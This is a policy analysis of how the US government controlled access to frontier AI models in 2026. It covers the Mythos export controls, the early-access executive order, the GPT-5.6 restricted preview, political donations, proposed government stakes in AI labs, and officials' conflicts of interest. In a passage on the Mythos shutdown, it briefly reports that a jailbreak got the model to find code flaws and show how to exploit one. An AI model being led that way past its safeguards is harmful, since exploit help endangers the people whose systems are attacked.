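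Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It published a 244-page description, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. About 50 organisations got access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

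In late April, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access to the model, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials seemed to worry that the model might reach the wrong hands and that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The second worry suggests that officials wanted to limit other people's access partly to protect their own. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

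No law let the White House block the plan. Transformer pointed out that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request, at the risk of worsening a bad relationship. On 2 June, after several weeks of discussions with the government and others, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would get access.

### What the June order provides

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. Labs were already giving the government early access to new models, as The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* noted, but the order turned this into a formal procedure. Section 3 of the text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four main parts:

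- Test: several agencies, including the NSA, develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities.
- Threshold: the NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- Early access: a developer may let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- Trusted partners: the developer and the government together select organisations that will get the model early, to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure.

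The government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model. If the partners then had it for another month before its public release, officials would be two months ahead of ordinary customers. A draft from May allowed the government 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 of the order does not authorise the government to require a licence for a new model, but it also does not rule out mandatory licensing, as people often say it does. Officials are not barred from requiring a licence under another law, and the order expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that failed to become a trusted partner could not sue under it.

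Law firms disagreed about how voluntary the procedure would be. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, WilmerHale emphasised that developers would still decide when to release their models, though it expected some of the terms to appear in government contracts. Ropes & Gray (2026) thought companies could come to feel obliged to follow the procedure, and called it significant that an intelligence agency would lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

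### The order that shut down Mythos and Fable

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different law. It sent Anthropic a letter putting export controls on two newer models: Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, and Fable 5, which was available to the public. Export controls normally restrict sending weapons or sensitive technology abroad, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply them to AI models and access to them. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees.

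Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, including the American public, to make sure it complied with a rule about foreigners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company would probably have struggled to check every user's nationality, and many American customers employ foreigners.

The government did not publish the letter. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the law firm Steptoe, one jailbreak got the model to identify security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw.

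The department restored access to the models in two stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. For those four days, organisations the government had approved could use Mythos 5, while the public could not even use Fable 5.

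### GPT-5.6 and its twenty companies

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to hold the model back. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. On 26 June, it gave around 20 companies a preview.

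Accounts of who chose those companies differ slightly. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. If OpenAI only informed officials, it kept the final decision. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* relayed a report that Sam Altman had told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. Steptoe found that the list was not public and that companies could not apply to join it.

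OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but objected to the process, writing that it should not "become the long-term default". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that OpenAI must have noticed what had just happened to Anthropic. This is plausible, since the export controls and the preview were only two weeks apart. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined GPT-5.6, with OpenAI's technical experts on hand in Washington, and the administration cleared a wider launch in early July, as Axios reported. OpenAI planned the public release for 9 July, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

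### Rules that few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which contains the detailed terms. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not reveal the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the test but not the framework, though a White House official told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

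Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting accepted it, and cited a source who said only a handful were in the room. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

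| Model | Who could use it early | Who chose them | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from April | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more, and reportedly the NSA | Anthropic, under pressure from the White House | Anthropic's long description of the model |
| Mythos 5, from 26 June | A small set of US organisations | The Commerce Department had to approve them | Anthropic's announcements |
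| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | Around 20 companies, after the government's own preview | OpenAI, reportedly with the government's approval | OpenAI's announcement, without a list or criteria |
| Covered frontier models, since August | The government, then trusted partners | Developers and the government together | The June order, but not the framework, the threshold or the partners |

Keeping the review framework secret could give large labs an advantage over smaller rivals, because labs that have read it can plan their launches around it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who let anyone download their models, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the text. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence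 Innovation and Security* (2026) says that the administration is not "picking winners and losers". Outsiders can't check this without seeing the framework or the list of partners.

### The security case

There are good reasons to test models before release. A model that finds security flaws helps whoever gets it first. Anthropic wrote that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the start of June. Suppose a model can find 1,000 flaws in widely used software and defenders can fix 30 a day. With a 30-day head start, defenders could fix 900 of them before attackers got the model, leaving 100. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could try to exploit all 1,000.

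A smaller group of defenders also makes a leak less likely. Keeping the test secret may help too, because foreign governments could learn from a published test which kinds of attack worry the NSA most. Transformer argued that private companies should not decide alone who gets such capabilities, although it criticised the White House for improvising. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

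This case is strongest when access leads to repairs. The order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for flaws and distribute fixes. But the NSA both defends American computer systems and spies on foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret and exploit it. The order leaves the rules for officials' use of early models to the unpublished framework, so the public doesn't know whether officials are limited to testing.

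### When caution and privilege look alike

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has criticised the order. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he praised the NSA's expertise and the plan to fix software flaws, but worried about a future in which the government controls access to the best models and the public doesn't know what those models can do. He said a government monopoly on frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes" for civil liberties, whoever is president.

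Ball's second argument is that secrecy leads to bad decisions. Millions of people can notice problems with a public model and suggest solutions, but he thought about 20 officials were designing these rules, most of them with little background in AI. He complained in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get a model approved. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he gave the interview, and OpenAI benefits from fewer limits on releases. But he had criticised the order when Trump signed it, and his concern about secrecy doesn't depend on which company he works for.

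The same arrangement can be a sensible precaution or a way for a few people to gain exclusive access, which Forethought counts among the main risk factors for a coup. In both cases, a lab holds back a powerful model, officials use it first, and a secret list determines who comes next. Even Ball, quoted by Steptoe, was unsure whether the government's action against Anthropic was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

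Some details would help to distinguish a precaution from collusion. A precaution should end once defenders have fixed the security flaws, and officials should be able to explain why one hospital or bank got the model and another didn't. Logs of what officials asked the model to do would be even more useful, if someone independent could read them. The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks, which fits a precaution. Mythos is less clear, because Anthropic still limited the later Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, though that may just reflect what the model can do.

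The public record shows that access was unequal, but not that any official misused it or that there was a corrupt exchange. Ball said that, if the reporting was right, the NSA had honoured Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Labs may hope for quicker approval or a say in the rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI both objected publicly to the restrictions, which looks more like a response to government pressure than part of a bargain. The danger is that officials now control a permission that labs value, and could trade it. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system that had no statute behind it, but a judge has nothing to review if a lab quietly agrees to a request.

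### Congress, courts and the opposition

The order directs officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and critical infrastructure operators get tools that may include covered frontier models. It makes no similar provision for Congress, the courts or political parties. Public accounts of early access mention companies and executive agencies, but most of the lists are secret, so a congressional office could have had access without the public knowing.

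Legislators got some information through briefings, but a briefing doesn't let them test what a model will do. Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in the spring on the cyber threats from their new models. Several senators later wrote to the administration with questions about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

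The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, though outsiders could not easily rule it out. Helping one party campaign would also not fit the order's stated purpose of protecting infrastructure. A smaller inequality already exists whenever officials hold back a model as too dangerous. Legislators who doubt the decision have to rely on the agency that tested the model or the company that built it, unless they can use the model themselves.

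## Donations, regulatory decisions and government shareholdings

Some leaders of AI labs gave large sums to President Trump's political causes while federal officials were deciding which models the labs could release. A large technology company nearly always has a decision pending in Washington, so a favourable one will sometimes follow a gift by coincidence. If a company gets six favourable decisions a year at random times, there is about a 34% chance that at least one will come within 25 days after a given gift.

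Four tests help to show whether a gift was made in exchange for a government decision: whether it came before officials had settled on the decision, how much the decision was worth to the donor, whether anyone documented a request, and what happened to companies that gave nothing. Even a suspicious gift may be legal, because US bribery law generally requires proof that an official agreed to act in return for something. Donors may also support a politician because they like the policies the politician has already proposed.

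### Gifts to MAGA Inc.

MAGA Inc. is Trump's main super PAC, a political committee that can accept donations of any size as long as no candidate controls how it spends them. But *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that Trump has called its funds "my money that I control". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million on the same day in September 2025, The Independent reported. The couple gave another $25 million that autumn to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. Brockman's largest earlier federal donation was $2,700, to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign.

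MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest*, 2026), and the Brockmans supplied about a quarter of it. In June 2026, *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) still described Brockman as the committee's largest donor. By September, Crypto.com had given more, with a total of $35 million.

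Brockman told Wired that he gives to shape AI policy, not to support a party, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. This is plausible and would make the gift ordinary political influence. It also means he hoped for something from the government in a field where his company has billions of dollars at stake.

Cases from other industries give some reason to suspect that donations influence regulatory decisions. Crosby and Sims report that the tobacco company Reynolds American gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in April 2026, and that its executives met Trump two days later and complained about a ban on fruit-flavoured vapes. Trump called the head of the Food and Drug Administration during the meeting, and within a week the company could sell the vapes. Crosby and Sims acknowledge that correlation does not establish causation.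 They also chose cases in which donors did well, and a fairer count would include donors who got nothing.

The examples also vary in strength. Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the data company Palantir, gave MAGA Inc. $1 million in December 2024, and Palantir later won a $30 million immigration contract, according to Market Realist. But Palantir had worked for the immigration agency for about a decade, under presidents of both parties, so it might well have won the contract without the donation.

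The money did Trump little good in the midterm elections. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC FORM 3X* (2026), its official filing of 3 December, shows that it paid out $471.2 million in 2026 and had $3.5 million left on 23 November. More than half went to a single new committee, No Going Back PAC, which received $265 million, according to Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*. Democrats still won 56 Senate seats and the largest House majority since 1990. MAGA Inc. also spent $41.3 million directly on general-election races that now have a declared winner, and only 1% of it backed the winning side, according to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*

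### The inauguration and the ballroom

Sam Altman gave $1 million of his own money to Trump's 2025 inauguration fund. Amazon, Google, Nvidia and Meta also gave $1 million each, although Kahn attributes Meta's gift to Mark Zuckerberg personally. In October 2025, the White House published a list of donors to its new ballroom, which Kahn says will cost $300 million. The list, which didn't include amounts, named Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

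Google's contribution is partly known because it came from a lawsuit settlement. Trump had sued YouTube, which Google owns, for suspending his account after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In September 2025, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million, including $22 million for the ballroom. Meta had settled a similar case in January 2025 for $25 million, most of it for Trump's presidential library. A judge had dismissed Trump's case against Twitter in 2022, so the companies had a reasonable chance of winning. They may have paid to avoid the cost of a trial, or to please a president who could hurt them in other ways.

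So many technology companies gave to the inauguration that these gifts can hardly explain why officials favoured one over another. The gifts were more like an entry fee, so it is more useful to compare how officials treated the donors with how they treated the few companies that gave nothing.

### State AI laws and the midterms

The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* points out that OpenAI stands to gain from the administration's plan to regulate AI federally instead of leaving regulation to the states. In December 2025, three months after the Brockmans' gift, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law,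 so the administration would need to win in court or persuade Congress to override state laws.

The earlier history makes the timing of Brockman's donation look less suspicious. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Later that month, the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funds. Trump's officials had therefore chosen this policy before Brockman donated, though the donation might have rewarded them or encouraged them to persist after the Senate vote.

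In its March 2025 public comments on the federal AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI rules for companies that voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. OpenAI proposed this exchange openly, and the relief would have covered its competitors too, so by the tests in this field the request counts as lobbying rather than collusion. The policy could still weaken a check on AI companies, because states such as California have passed AI safety laws that have no federal equivalent.

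AI companies then took opposite sides in the midterms. Leading the Future, which also received large donations from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supported candidates who wanted a single set of national rules and opposed some who favoured strict state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and opposes broad federal pre-emption of state laws. Meta funded its own committees for state elections. Anthropic gave nothing to Trump's committee, but its critics could reasonably say that it too was paying for the rules it wanted.

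### Paying for permission to export chips

It is risky to infer a trade from timing, as a case involving AI chips shows. In early April 2025, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club where seats reportedly cost $1 million. On 9 April, NPR reported that the administration had shelved a plan to restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. But that same day, officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence for those sales. The company warned investors that the decision could cost it $5.5 billion.

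Officials changed course in July, after Huang met Trump again. The following month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Trump himself described the negotiation to reporters, saying that he had asked Nvidia for 20% and Huang had bargained him down.

The money was supposed to go to the government, and AMD got the same terms as Nvidia, so the arrangement was neither hidden nor exclusive. It was still a troubling way to run export controls, because a 15% payment would not make H20 sales to China safer if they endangered national security, and officials had little reason to block the sales if they didn't. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for licences. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved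 Chinese customers if the government got 25%. The next month, the administration put a 25% tariff on such chips passing through the United States on their way abroad, which gave it a firmer legal basis for collecting the money.

### Antitrust cases that did not go away

Meta did more than most companies to win Trump over. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, had accused Meta of buying Instagram and WhatsApp to eliminate competitors. Kahn writes that Zuckerberg put Trump's ally Dana White on Meta's board, promoted the Republican Joel Kaplan to head its global affairs team, and replaced its content moderation system with notes written by users. Meta also hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump adviser.

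The FTC took Meta to trial anyway, in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zuckerberg had offered about $1 billion to settle, far less than the FTC wanted. A judge ruled for Meta that November, and the FTC appealed in January 2026. If the administration had wanted to repay Meta quietly, it could have accepted the defeat. Kahn still concludes that flattery and donations have largely kept companies such as Meta, Amazon and Apple from becoming new targets. That is possible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the actions that officials decided not to take.

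Google's search case is more ambiguous. In March 2025, two months after Google donated to Trump's inauguration, the Justice Department dropped a demand that the company sell its stakes in AI companies. One of those stakes was in Anthropic, which had given Trump nothing and had told the court that a forced sale would harm it. The department kept asking for a much bigger remedy, the sale of Google's Chrome browser, until the judge refused to order it in September.

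### How the government came to own part of Intel

On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over past investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on 22 August Intel agreed to sell the government 9.9% of its shares for $8.9 billion. Trump stopped calling for Tan to resign. The government had already awarded Intel the $8.9 billion, mostly as grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises American chip factories.

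The sequence suggests that Intel acted partly under threat, as Anthropic was later asked to do. But Tan also benefited, because the government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote its shares with the board on most questions. This gave Intel's management a large shareholder that would rarely oppose it. A lab's founders might want a similar promise, since even a small government stake could help them resist other shareholders, who are supposed to be a check on insiders.

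Officials could call the Intel deal a financial success. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, although chip stocks had risen generally. At five times its original price, the government's stake would be worth about $44 billion. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* reports that Trump said he "should be a stockbroker". The government has also taken stakes in mining and quantum computing companies, often in exchange for federal money that originally didn't require them to give up shares.

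### Five per cent of OpenAI, or fifty

Altman had promoted public ownership of AI companies for about a year before Trump endorsed the idea in June 2026. Axios' *Trump* reports that Altman raised it privately with administration officials, and then on Capitol Hill with leaders of both parties and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. OpenAI also published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" in April. Trump told reporters that it "could be a beautiful thing" for Americans to become partners in the companies.

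On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $850bn. The talks were at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), and OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would make top AI companies pay a one-time 50% tax in shares.

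| | Intel's stake | OpenAI's offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 9.9% | 5% | 50% |
| How the government gets it | In exchange for grants and other federal funds | As a gift, ideally from every large lab | As a one-time tax on top AI companies |
| Approximate value | $8.9 billion at first, about $44 billion by July 2026 | $42.5 billion | $425 billion from OpenAI alone |
| Could the company refuse? | Yes, at some risk | Yes | No |
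| Legal basis | The CHIPS Act | Probably needs a new act of Congress | Needs a new act of Congress |

As far as public reports show, OpenAI had not handed over any shares by early December 2026, and Sanders's bill had not become law. The Democrats' victory may help Sanders, an independent who usually votes with them, but most bills need 60 Senate votes and the Democrats will have 56 seats. Congress can pass some taxes by a simple majority, though Trump could veto them. A voluntary deal would also need approval from a Congress that Trump's opponents control.

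Supporters of public ownership worry that AI will move income from workers to shareholders. Many households own few shares or none, so they could lose wages without gaining from the companies' growth. A public fund would give them part of the gains. Anthropic has backed a related idea, capital accounts for everyone, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, so such a scheme can last.

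A 5% stake in OpenAI, worth $42.5 billion, comes to $125 for each of 340 million Americans, which would not make them rich, contrary to Trump's suggestion. Sanders's 50% would come to $1,250 each from OpenAI, plus whatever the other companies paid. These are one-off sums, and a fund that kept the shares would pay much less each year unless their value rose enormously.

OpenAI may have had other reasons for its offer. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a "political move" to win the administration's favour. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that the labs may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Such a trade could be reasonable for shareholders, who would break even if giving up 5% of the company lowered by ten percentage points the chance of a government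 measure that would halve its value.

### When the regulator owns shares

A government with shares in a lab would gain when the lab's value rose and lose when it fell. With 5% of OpenAI, it would lose $4.25 billion on paper if holding back a dangerous model cut the company's value by 10%. The officials deciding whether to hold the model back would know this. If the shares were held in accounts in voters' names, voters would know it too, and they might punish a president who made their savings shrink.

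A good objection to this worry is that the 21% federal corporate tax already gives the government a larger interest in the labs' profits than a 5% stake would, and that $4.25 billion is tiny next to federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. But the tax applies to every profitable company, whereas shares tie the government to particular ones. Share prices also react within minutes, which gives a president who boasts about the market a personal reason to care.

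The conflict of interest would be greatest if the government owned part of one lab and none of its competitors. An export order like the one that made Anthropic switch off Mythos and Fable would then hurt a rival of the lab it partly owned, and nobody could be sure whether that had influenced the decision. Equal stakes in every large lab would remove that bias, but would give the government a reason to protect those labs from newcomers and from developers who give their models away.

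David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has opposed government stakes partly because of what Democrats might do with them. His concern applies to any party. Voting shares would let officials influence who ran a lab, and a president could trade that influence for privileged access to its models. A fund could reduce these dangers by holding only non-voting shares, under managers the president could not dismiss. Some critics prefer a plain tax, which raises money without making the government an owner. A state that relied heavily on revenue from the shares or the tax would still face the "resource curse" that Forethought describes.

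OpenAI's offer of shares became public while officials were still limiting the release of GPT-5.6. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) carried a Reuters report that linked the offer to wider scrutiny of AI companies in Washington. A week after the news, OpenAI planned to release the model to everyone. Altman had proposed the idea of offering shares long before the model was ready, and officials had lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models two days before the news, without any reported offer of shares. Both facts make it less likely that the offer led officials to permit the release, despite the timing.

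### What happened to the lab that gave Trump nothing

In a leaked memo, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, blamed the administration's hostility partly on Anthropic's failure to donate to Trump or give him "dictator-style praise". Kahn thinks he was probably right. Officials did treat Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, which they asked, but did not legally order, to delay a model.

Yet Anthropic differed from OpenAI in many ways besides its donations. It hired several officials from the Biden administration, supported state AI laws that the White House opposed and rejected contract terms that OpenAI accepted. Amodei had reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" before the 2024 election. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that he also refused a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Any of these could have angered officials, so one company's bad treatment can't show what effect a donation would have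 had.

The size of earlier Pentagon agreements, however, showed no sign that officials were rewarding donors. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans in 2024, while Anthropic gave Trump nothing. Yet in summer 2025, Musk's company xAI and Anthropic got agreements with the same maximum value.

Applied to the main cases, the four tests give these results:

| Alleged trade | Sequence | Value to the company | Documented request | Companies that gave nothing | Best description |
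|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman's gift for action against state laws | Policy came before the gift | Large, but shared by all labs | Yes, public, but not tied to the gift | Would benefit equally | Legal influence |
| Meta's gifts for an end to its antitrust case | Gifts came before the trial | Potentially very large | Reported settlement offers | No favour to compare | No trade completed |
| Chip revenue for export licences | Agreed together | Access to the Chinese market | Yes, Trump described the bargaining | No similar company known | Proven exchange, made openly |
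| Intel's shares for federal funds | Threat, then a deal in 15 days | $8.9 billion and relief from attack | Yes, published terms | No similar company known | Proven exchange under pressure |
| OpenAI's 5% for the release of GPT-5.6 | Idea came before the delay | Potentially large | For public ownership, not for the release | Anthropic's models also cleared | Inference from timing |

The two proven exchanges involve chipmakers, and in both the government got money or shares for the public treasury. Neither shows an AI lab secretly buying a decision, but this administration's willingness to bargain over permissions and grants that the law treats as matters of security or industrial policy makes a private deal easier to imagine. Labs have seen that a company can give generously and still face an antitrust appeal or a delayed model. A donor who can't count on getting anything in return may stop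 giving, or may seek firmer promises next time.

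## People who hold company and government roles at once or in turn

Someone who owns part of an AI lab and also works for the government can make an official decision that benefits the lab and profit from it without anyone's help, whereas a donor has to hope that an official will return the favour. Because this person doesn't have to propose a trade or trust a partner with a secret, the distrust that might break up other partnerships gives no protection.

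The two roles can also come one after the other. Suppose an official who earns $200,000 a year sees a 20% chance of later getting a job at a lab that pays $2 million a year. If annoying the lab would cut that chance to 5%, the official's expected future pay would fall by $270,000 a year, which is more than their current salary, even if the lab has never mentioned a job.

### What US law forbids

The main rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208. It bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, according to an ethics letter from a nominee for an Army post, published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025). The statute also counts the interests of a spouse, an outside employer, and any company with which the official is negotiating for a job. Prosecutors don't have to prove a bargain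 or even a profit. But a "particular matter" means something like a contract, a licence or a rule for one industry, so the statute doesn't cover broad policy that affects many different groups. It also exempts the president and vice president.

An official with a conflict of interest can stay out of the matter, sell the asset or get a waiver. A waiver requires the official's own agency to find that the interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's work.

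Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that agencies could use outside experts as temporary staff. These employees can work up to 130 days in any 365-day period. The conflict-of-interest statute applies to them, but unlike regular employees, they can take private pay for the time they spend on government work.

Another statute, § 207, limits what people can do after they leave government. Former officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case they worked on, and senior ones can't lobby their old department on any matter for at least a year. Most can still join a company immediately and advise it behind the scenes. An official who awarded the company a contract of more than $10 million usually has to wait a year before accepting pay from it.

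### Musk, DOGE and Grok

Elon Musk controlled xAI while he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending. A White House official swore in court that Musk was only an adviser, with no authority to make decisions himself, but Trump later told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. In March, a federal judge found that Musk had probably used powers that the Constitution reserves for properly appointed officers when DOGE dismantled the US foreign aid agency. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later, partly because it doubted that Musk had made the decisions to dismantle the agency.

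Musk was a special government employee, so the conflict-of-interest statute applied to him. The White House said he would excuse himself if he came across a conflict, which left him to decide whether he had one. His financial disclosure was confidential, and the White House published no list of matters he had stayed out of.

DOGE staff gained access to tax, personnel and Social Security records. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that much of this data could help Musk's businesses, for example as training data for AI models, but acknowledged that it was unclear what DOGE employees were doing with it. In January 2026, the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff at the Social Security Administration had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and that the agency could not tell exactly what they had put there. The filing is good evidence that staff were careless with the data,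 but it did not connect the data sharing to xAI.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that DOGE was using a customised version of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to analyse government data, and had encouraged staff at the Department of Homeland Security to use it. The department denied that DOGE had pushed any particular product.

Musk left the government at the end of May 2025. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reports that in July, xAI announced its Pentagon agreement and a listing that let other agencies buy its products. A former Pentagon employee told NBC News that nobody had discussed xAI as a supplier before he left in March, while Musk was at DOGE. But three competitors got similar agreements, and when xAI offered Grok to every federal agency that September for 42 cents each, OpenAI and Anthropic were already offering their models for a dollar. The late addition of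 xAI is suspicious, but an official who just wanted all the leading suppliers might also have added it.

### David Sacks and the waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025 while remaining a partner in his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He had more say over AI policy than most full-time officials. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, credits him with co-writing the AI Action Plan, writing the order against state AI laws, and negotiating sales of American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates.

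Sacks sold large investments before and during his time in the job. He and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Fortune (2025). He was also selling his interests in large AI companies, including xAI and Meta, according to a White House memo that Axios (2025) described in June. But he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Selling the stakes in labs gave him less reason to favour one lab over another, but he could still gain from light regulation, which would help most of the firms in which he kept investments.

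The White House gave him waivers for the rest. The crypto waiver, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, covered "particular matters of general applicability", meaning rules for the whole industry but not a decision about one company. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the White House had justified the waiver on the grounds that his remaining stakes in private crypto companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments. This reasoning favors the rich, since 3.8% would be $38 million for someone with $1 billion invested.

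Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert, told NPR that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that amounted to a pardon in advance. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. Under the statute, however, the White House decides whether to grant a waiver, and the ethics office only advises. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the crypto waiver. Senator Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury introduced a bill that would require the office's agreement (Senator Warren's office, 2025).

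Warren and seven other legislators also asked whether Sacks had stayed within his 130-day limit. Any day with more than trivial government work counts toward it. Sacks had said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Two and a half working days a week in Washington comes to 130 a year, so he would have reached the limit even if he did no government work on his other days. Craft said Sacks was keeping under the limit, but the government did not publish the count.

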